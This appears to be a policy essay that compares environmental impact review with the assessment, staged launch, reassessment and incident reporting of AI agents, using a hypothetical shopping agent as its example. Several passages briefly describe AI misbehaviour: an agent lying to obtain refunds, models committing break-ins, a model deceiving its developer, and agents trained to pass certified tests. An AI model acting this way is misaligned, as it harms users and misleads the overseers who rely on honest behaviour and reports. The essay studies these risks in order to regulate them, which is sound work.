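A separate clause preserves agencies' authority under other laws and treaties. The environmental group Earthjustice (2026) argues that this clause and the last exception would have very little effect, because a court would almost certainly not read them so broadly that they cancelled the rest of the section. It therefore still expects "forever permits", including some that an agency granted illegally. It also points out that the word "immediate" could exclude a project that slowly raises people's risk of cancer.

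Arnold & Porter reads the limits more narrowly. In its view, the exception for applicable law lets agencies adopt new rules that apply to everyone and enforce them against projects that already have permits. Routine enforcement of a permit's own conditions would usually not count as altering the permit.

Agencies always act under some law, so a very broad reading of the exception would leave the section nothing to prohibit, while a very narrow reading would make the exception pointless. A court could avoid both results by allowing agencies to make general rules but not to take action aimed at a single project. That would fit the section's purpose, but it would not help much if one marsh dried out.

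The possible cost may also discourage agencies from trying to prove an exception. As introduced, the bill made an agency that tried and failed pay the developer 25 to 50% of the developer's costs. The November text lowered the standard of proof and required evidence of bad faith for additional damages. Bookbinder still thinks the risk of billions of dollars in penalties would stop agencies from trying.

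If Arnold & Porter is right about enforcement, an agency can protect itself by writing the response into the permit from the start. If the permit already requires a pump when water falls below a certain level, ordering one would enforce the permit, whereas adding that condition five years later would probably alter it. The act therefore makes precise adaptive management more valuable and a vague promise to "monitor and adapt" nearly worthless.

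### How an AI agent changes after release

An embankment stays much the same for decades, but an AI agent can change every week. The shopping agent's developer might replace the model, add a tool for trading shares, or raise the amount the agent may spend without asking. The users can change too, for example if a charity gives the agent to people with dementia. If a new model raised the rate of unwanted acts from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, there would be 4,000 a week instead of 2,000, and the original assessment would still give the old rate.

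Current rules and policies use several triggers for reassessment. The table shows how they apply when the shopping agent gets a new tool for trading shares but its model stays the same.

| Instrument | What triggers reassessment | Would the share-trading tool count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose | No, because neither shopping nor share trading is on the high-risk list |
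| EU code of practice | Material changes in a model's abilities, tools or use, or serious incidents, if they undermine the case that systemic risks are acceptable; also at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Only if it affects a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not, because the model is the same |
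| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | A large rise in abilities, or a change in deployment that makes earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable | Only if it affects a severe risk |
| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | A new risk report every three to six months | Perhaps in the next report, if it affects a catastrophic risk |

The code of practice comes closest to what is needed for agents, because it lists new tools and new uses, as well as new models, as reasons to reassess. It also requires developers to finish the reassessment before they release any deliberate change that makes it necessary.

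A retailer that adapts a rented model could escape these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Adding a payment tool requires no training, so it would not meet this threshold.

Fixed dates and triggers catch different problems. A review every six months would eventually reveal that the agent's users had become older and less able to check its purchases, even if nobody had changed the software. But that review could come five months after a harmful update. The developer could reassess the agent at least twice a year, and also before adding any tool or permission that can cause irreversible harm.

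### Incident reports

SB 53 also requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

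The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report that depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

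For high-risk systems, the act itself sets a general limit of 15 days, with shorter ones for deaths and the worst disruptions.

Almost none of the shopping agent's 2,000 unwanted acts a week would meet these definitions. A non-refundable flight bought by mistake is a serious loss to one user, but an emergency office would not consider it serious. The email that revealed a user's illness would probably count as a personal data breach under European data protection law, which generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the authority.

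The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so it can avoid having to report one by not looking. Anthropic, for example, learned of its models' break-ins only by searching its own records. Companies that have to report incidents should therefore also have to monitor for them.

Small incidents are more informative together than separately. If the developer sent a regulator a monthly count of unwanted acts, sorted by type and software version, the regulator could see that false refund claims had tripled after an update. This would be harder to notice in fifteen long reports about individual refunds.

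### A staged launch of the shopping agent

The developer can limit the harm from a bad forecast by releasing the agent to a few users first. For example, if 5,000 users try it for one week and each generates 20 actions, the 100,000 actions should include about one unwanted act.

If unwanted acts happen independently at the forecast rate, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them is e⁻¹/*k*!, and the chance of seeing five or more is about one in 270. Five unwanted acts would therefore be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. The best estimate would be five times the forecast, or 10,000 unwanted acts a week at full scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3,200 to 23,000, so even its lower end is well above the forecast of 2,000.

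The developer should also check what the five acts have in common. If all five came from one user's badly configured calendar, they count as one fault and are weaker evidence of the overall rate. If they came from five users who had all asked for refunds, the developer has found that the agent's handling of refunds needs fixing.

Seeing none is much weaker evidence, because it would happen 37% of the time if the forecast was right, 14% if the true rate was double the forecast and 5% if it was triple. The developer could only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in 100,000, so it could not advertise the agent as safer than forecast.

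These calculations assume that somebody notices every unwanted act. If monitors notice only one in five, they would see none 37% of the time even if the true rate were five times the forecast. With only 5,000 users, the developer can ask each one to review the 20 actions the agent took for them that week. It should also ask the restaurants and shops, because users may not know about reservations that the agent never cancelled.

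Checking the forecast for costly and irreversible acts requires a far larger sample. At the forecast rate of one in 10 million actions, the expected number in the first week is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance of seeing none. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance of seeing none would still be 90%. To distinguish the forecast rate from double that rate with reasonable confidence, the developer needs about 100 million actions, in which it should expect ten such acts at the forecast rate and 20 at double the rate.

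The developer could therefore expand in three stages, and fix in advance the number of acts that would stop it.

| Stage | Actions | Forecast | Halt at | Chance of halting if the forecast is right | Chance of halting if the true rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 users for one week | 100,000 | 1 unwanted act | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 100,000 users for one week | 2 million | 20 unwanted acts | 30 | 2% | 96% |
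| 1 million users for five weeks | 100 million | 10 costly and irreversible acts | 16 | 5% | 84% |

The first stage can detect only a very bad forecast. The second is large enough to detect a doubling of ordinary unwanted acts, and the developer should keep counting these acts in the third stage.

A single costly and irreversible act should also halt the first stage, because its forecast probability is only 1%. In the second stage the probability is 18%, so one such act could easily be bad luck. The developer should still pause to investigate, because a delay of a few days does little harm compared with a fault that could empty somebody's bank account.

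Instead of waiting for ten people to suffer serious losses, the developer can learn faster by counting near misses. In the earlier example, where the agent asks for confirmation before spending more than $200 a day, users refused 14 harmful purchases for every six serious acts that got through. Counting the refusals as well gives the developer 20 events to study instead of six.

If a stage halts, the developer should find the cause, correct it and restart that stage's count from zero, because the earlier actions came from a different version of the agent. The developer also shouldn't keep adding weeks after a bad one until the average looks better, because with enough extra weeks, even an agent that is worse than forecast may briefly appear to meet the target.

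Some effects will not show up while the launch is small. At 100,000 users, the agent would add 40 requests an hour to the city's booking system, compared with 4,000 at full scale, and few shops would rewrite their pages to steer it. Criminals may also ignore it until it has more users. The developer needs separate halting points for these effects during the final expansion from 1 million to 10 million users, such as a slower booking website or a rise of more than five cents in what the agent pays for the same goods.

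## Arguments for and against environmental review as a model for AI

In 1996 Blair Stewart, New Zealand's assistant privacy commissioner, compared privacy assessments with environmental impact statements. Legal scholars later turned the comparison into detailed proposals for regulating surveillance, police software and eventually AI in general. Governments have tried parts of these proposals, and Colorado has already abandoned its version.

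### From surveillance to algorithms

In *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, Froomkin (2015) argued that mass surveillance resembles pollution because whoever collects the data benefits while the people under surveillance are harmed. He proposed that anyone planning to watch the public on a large scale should first publish a Privacy Impact Notice describing the plan and its likely effects. In its broadest form, the duty would cover companies as well as governments, and opponents could sue over an incomplete notice.

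Froomkin wanted the notice to come before any money was spent, and a case in Seattle illustrates why. The city's police used a $2.6 million federal grant to install a wireless network with 160 access points, which could track any wi-fi device within range. When a local newspaper revealed this, the police promised to switch the network off until the city had debated privacy rules, but they had already paid for equipment that made tracking easy.

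Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed an "algorithmic impact statement", modelled on NEPA, for software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Such software can send more patrols to neighbourhoods where the police already make most of their arrests. At the time, the only two independent evaluations, from Chicago and from Shreveport, Louisiana, found no benefit over traditional policing. Under the proposal, a police department would compare several programs with each other and with using none, and measure how well each option worked and how unequally it treated racial groups. The public would comment on a draft of the statement.

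The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the proposal to all public agencies. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that agencies assess software before acquiring it, publish the results for comment and later give outside researchers access to the working system. People could also challenge an inadequate assessment. The duty would cover free software too, because the New Orleans police had paid nothing for software from the data company Palantir, and the lack of payment made it less visible to the city council.

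Private companies build almost all of this software, even for governments. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) asked what would happen if these companies had to write the assessments. He gave the assessments two goals: making developers consider harm early, and creating records from which the public and lawmakers can learn. He expected the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to undermine the first goal, since only the developer has the expertise to do the assessment and could therefore do it badly. The records could still be useful even if many companies complied grudgingly.

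Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) warned in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that what assessors measure can drift from the harm people suffer. An environmental study may report the level of a pollutant in a river but not the illnesses of people who drink from it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* explains that an assessor of hiring software might measure the difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a qualified woman doesn't get the job.

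The shopping agent's developer could make the same mistake if it tracks complaints because they are easy to count. Suppose users complain about 200 of the 2,000 unwanted acts a week. If the developer hides the complaint form behind two more menus, complaints might fall to 100. The developer would then report in its assessment that harm had halved, although the agent still commits 2,000 unwanted acts a week.

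Data & Society also points out that software can do harm when it works as intended. A facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest if it confuses two people, but even a system that identifies everybody correctly can frighten people away from a protest, and an assessment that measures only accuracy would miss that harm.

### What governments have adopted

Canada went furthest, requiring federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and then publishes the final results.

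The scoring has some of the weaknesses that Metcalf and colleagues feared. Questions about the effects on people and the environment account for at most 52 of the 169 risk points, while questions about the system's data account for up to 55. Some of the data questions concern privacy, which matters in itself, but a system could still get a high score for its data and a low one for its effects. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score, even on risk questions, where the lowest score means the least risk.

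Few assessments were published in the early years. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) identified five published examples and no other scheme of this kind in operation anywhere. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18. By November 2025, the government's first register of its AI systems listed more than 400 at 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register includes early research and tools that make no administrative decisions, so these figures don't mean that departments ignored the duty hundreds of times.

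A 2024 Colorado law would have made companies assess the AI systems they use for important decisions about jobs, housing or health care. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that opposed the change, reports that a new bill removed this requirement. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2026, before the requirement took effect. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation. Companies will still have to tell people about certain automated decisions and sometimes let them ask for a human review.

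The EU has postponed its assessment requirement for deployers until December 2027, and the US Congress has not passed a 2022 bill that would have required companies to assess their algorithms. So experience with mandatory assessments comes mainly from one government's review of its own software.

### The argument in steps

The case for requiring assessments of AI systems can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

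- AI developers impose effects on people who never agreed to them.
- Developers can foresee some of these effects before release.
- Having to write the effects down changes what developers decide.
- Outsiders can test the document and expose its errors.
- The benefits are worth more than the delay.
- Developers should therefore have to publish an assessment before release.

Each premise may hold for some products but not others. For example, a spell checker has almost no effect on people who don't use it, while an agent that makes reservations can cost restaurants money every evening.

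### Could outsiders sue instead?

Few dispute that the shopping agent affects outsiders, but critics can argue that liability would deal with this better than an assessment. If a restaurant could claim $60 for every table that an agent reserved and abandoned, the developer would have a reason to fix the problem and could choose the cheapest solution without an official having to read a report.

Lawsuits work best when the loss is large and the victim knows who caused it. A restaurant is unlikely to sue over $60, and may not know that an agent made the booking. Selbst similarly argues that existing law is hard to use against biased hiring software and unsafe medical AI because the public knows so little about how companies build these systems.

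An assessment could supply some of the missing evidence, so the two approaches can support each other. They can also conflict, because a developer that expects restaurants to use its assessment in court has a reason to describe abandoned reservations vaguely.

### Can anyone foresee the harm?

Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that impact assessment assumes too much. He divided algorithms' harms into the foreseeable and the unforeseeable, and feared that the second group was "quite large". He said many scandals involved "things that no one would have wanted", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

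AI developers also lack a settled science for predicting what an agent will do, like the one hydrologists use to predict water levels. A developer can't calculate from a model's design and training data whether an agent will lie to get a refund. The developer has to run the agent and observe it, and the tests may never create the conditions in which the agent lies.

Environmental forecasts are less reliable than this contrast suggests, since the numerical predictions in Buckley's Australian audit averaged only 44% accuracy. An unwanted result may also have been easy to find. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The test needed only 1,270 photographs, so the companies could have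 run it before release.

Even an incomplete forecast can prevent harm. Suppose the shopping agent's developer anticipates the kinds of mistake behind 1,500 of the 2,000 unwanted acts a week, and its precautions stop 60% of those. The agent would commit 900 fewer unwanted acts a week, even though nobody foresaw the kinds of mistake behind the other 500. The danger is that the developer or a regulator treats the forecast as complete and stops looking for other kinds of mistake.

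Selbst argues that impact assessments are most useful when the public can't discover a project's effects and its creators can estimate them but have too little incentive to do so. This applies to false refund claims, which the developer can measure by staging refund requests. Assessments are less useful for effects that even the developer can't estimate, because the developer can do little more than acknowledge the uncertainty and say what it will monitor after release. Canada's guidance likewise says that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, and it requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule.

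### Do assessments change decisions?

Researchers can't randomly exempt some projects from environmental review and compare the outcomes, so evidence about NEPA's influence comes mostly from case studies, interviews and the opinions of people who work with it.

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Both agencies had to hire environmental specialists to write their environmental impact statements, and these specialists had more influence over projects when outside critics could support them with the threat of a lawsuit. Culhane, who audited the forecasts in these statements, wrote in 1990 that agencies now considered environmental effects in decisions about natural resources, which he called a simple but important result.

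In a 1997 study of NEPA's first 25 years, the Council on Environmental Quality concluded that the law was a success, though the Council was not a neutral judge. The study also found that agencies sometimes consulted the public only after they had effectively made their decision.

Much of the influence of environmental review may come before anyone writes a full impact statement. Selbst and Froomkin both cite the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, who argued that agencies improve their projects early to avoid the cost of a full statement. If he is right, the final decision will often match the study because the agency has already dropped the worst design. But the two will also match if officials approve whatever the proponent wrote, so the 93–95% match that Murray and colleagues found in British Columbia fits both explanations.

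AI developers also weigh test results against other goals. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that scored slightly worse on safety but that its employees found much more usable. A company can publish clear evidence of serious harm and go ahead anyway, as BC Hydro did with its dam.

Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy their customers, such as an agent that buys the wrong shoes. They have less reason to stop an agent from making restaurant bookings that go unused, because the restaurant loses money while the customer is satisfied. Selbst expects assessments to improve designs only at companies that feel a social obligation and do more than the rules require. At other companies, an assessment would probably protect restaurants only if a regulator or court could enforce it.

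### Can outsiders test the document?

Outsiders can check an environmental assessment more easily than a developer's assessment of an unreleased AI agent. Anyone with binoculars can visit a marsh and check a consultant's bird count, but outsiders can check the error rate a developer reports for its agent only if the developer gives them access, as Anthropic has given METR. After release, the agent becomes easier to check than the marsh. A researcher with an account can test a shopping agent hundreds of times in an afternoon, while an ecologist may have to wait until spring for the birds to return.

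Access alone isn't enough. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment holds a company to account only if it goes to a "forum", a body that can demand changes or provide a remedy. A company that commissions its own human rights assessment and decides which findings to act on is its own forum, though public criticism may still put pressure on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar objection to Canada's scheme, where it is unclear whether people can contest the published results.

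Most people will never read an assessment of any length. Froomkin replies that they don't need to if journalists and campaign groups read it for them. In 2014 the news site BuzzFeed revealed that a company had put tracking devices in New York's phone booths, and within hours the mayor's office promised to remove them. Chicago had designed its street sensors not to record information identifying individual phones, and its plans caused no outcry.

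These examples involved secret tracking, which makes a good news story. A table in an assessment showing that agents abandon 600 restaurant reservations a week probably wouldn't get press coverage. A trade association might notice the figure, but only if the developer reported it separately from users' complaints.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing how often an agent fails a test. A developer can report how many false refund claims its agent made in 10,000 staged requests without revealing how it trained the model. Secrecy is harder to avoid when the evidence is working instructions for an attack or research methods that would help a competitor.

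### How much delay is too much?

Full environmental impact statements are long and slow to complete. The Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. In January 2025, it reported that the median had fallen to a little over two years for statements completed in 2024. Before Congress set page limits, the statements averaged 661 pages.

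Permitting reformers argue that these delays often harm the environment, because NEPA applies to clean energy projects as well as coal mines. A common example is SunZia, a power line that carries wind power west from New Mexico. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. NEPA did not cause all of the delay, since the Defense Department also objected to part of the route near a missile range.

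Agencies can be slow because they lack staff, not only because the law requires a long study. John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny examined about 41,000 Forest Service decisions in a 2022 article, *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*. They traced many delays to small budgets, staff turnover, slow answers from applicants and the requirements of other laws. They also found that less detailed reviews often did not lead to faster decisions.

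An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. If companies submit 200 agents a year and each review takes one person four weeks, the regulator has 800 weeks of work a year. Eight reviewers who each work 45 weeks a year can do 360, so more than half the agents would still be waiting at the end of the first year. With 18 reviewers, the regulator could keep up without shortening any review.

Governments can also complete reviews quickly when they want to. In April 2025 the US Interior Department announced emergency procedures that cut environmental assessments for energy projects to about 14 days and full statements to about 28. It finished its assessment of a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. An agency can therefore produce a document within one AI release cycle, but 11 days leave little time for outsiders to find mistakes in it.

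A two-year study would be useless for most AI releases. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so by the time a two-year study of Sol was finished, OpenAI would have replaced the model several times. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its own stricter requirements were already slowing its releases.

Whether a shorter delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the assessment prevents. If the shopping agent is worth $1 a week to each of its 10 million users, a 30-day delay costs them about $43 million. Serious acts cost people $5.2 million a year, and steering by shops costs users another $52 million. If the assessment led to changes that halved both losses, it would save $28.6 million a year, which would cover the cost of the delay in 18 months. If the developer did most of the work while building the agent and delayed the release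 by only a week, the savings would cover the cost in about 18 weeks.

The calculation leaves out harm to restaurants and sellers, and including it would strengthen the case for an assessment. It also assumes that the changes remain in place when the developer replaces the model. If they lasted only six months, they would save $14.3 million, enough to justify the one-week delay but not the 30-day one.

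Selbst adds that some of the cost of an assessment may be useful. When technology is cheap, police departments are tempted to adopt software without considering whether they need it, and the added expense would make them pause. This argument is weaker for a company that has already decided to build a product, unless the assessment comes early enough to change the design.

### Where AI differs from a road

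A road has a fixed site, so the transport department knows which neighbours to notify. The shopping agent has no such site, so its developer could instead consult associations of restaurants, shops and consumers, but people whom no association represents would be easy to overlook.

A fault in an agent with 10 million users can reach all of them on the same day, much farther than the effects of one embankment. This makes assessment better value, since a $1 million study would cost only 10 cents per user. The developer can also correct every copy with a single update, which nobody can do for a hundred badly built roads. But if the developer publishes the model for download, it can't recall the copies, so the case for studying the model first is much stronger.

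Requiring only domestic companies to assess their products would give foreign rivals an advantage. If Europe required an assessment from every company that sells a shopping agent to Europeans, a foreign developer couldn't avoid it by building its agent elsewhere. However, the rule would be hard to enforce for foreign models that people download and run on their own computers. A rival could also earn money in other markets while a more careful developer waited for its assessment, so a long delay could still weaken that developer.

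The hardest difference to overcome in the United States is that many AI releases need no public permit. NEPA applies to a private road when the road needs federal money or permits. A government can similarly require an assessment when it buys AI, as AI Now proposed, or when a developer wants something else from the government. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute designed an assessment for the NHS AI Lab, part of Britain's health service, that companies would complete before getting access to data held by a public body.

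The shopping agent needs neither a public customer nor public data, so a government would have to create a new legal duty to assess it. In the United States, a company might challenge that duty under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. EPIC reports that the AI company xAI brought such a challenge to the earlier Colorado law in April 2026. The state then removed many of the disputed provisions, so the case may end without a ruling on whether a state can require such assessments.

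### Exemptions, class assessments and deadlines

A government could avoid much of the delay by copying NEPA's exemptions. Froomkin wanted categorical exclusions for kinds of data collection that do little harm, along with "red flags" that would trigger closer study. A regulator might similarly exempt shopping agents that can recommend products but not buy them. An agent that can spend money would need a short assessment, and one that can make large irreversible payments would need a full one.

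Exemptions also give developers a reason to build safer products. If an agent qualified for a shorter assessment only when users could cancel every purchase within 24 hours, some developers would add that feature to save time. Selbst welcomed the same effect in policing, where he expected companies to sell certified tests that police departments could use to show their software did not discriminate. If certified tests were used for AI agents, developers might train their agents to pass them, so the regulator would have to change the tests regularly.

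One assessment could also cover a whole class of systems. Suppose twelve developers make agents that reserve restaurant tables, and studying each agent separately would take 500 hours, or 6,000 in total. A regulator might instead spend 1,000 hours on a joint study and set common rules, such as requiring agents to cancel spare bookings within an hour. If each developer then spent 100 hours showing that its agent followed the rules, the total would be 2,200 hours.

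An assessment of a class of products can be wrongly applied to a product that doesn't belong in the class. A charity that gives an agent to people with dementia should not be able to rely on a study of ordinary users. US agencies check for unusual circumstances before they apply a categorical exclusion, and an AI regulator would need the same check.

Deadlines would protect developers from endless reviews. For example, the regulator could have 30 days to approve an assessment, ask for missing evidence or object. But if developers could release an agent whenever the regulator missed the deadline, an understaffed regulator would end up letting through agents whose assessments nobody had read. For agents that can cause irreversible harm, it would be safer to allow only a small launch after a missed deadline, perhaps to 5,000 users, until the regulator finished its review.
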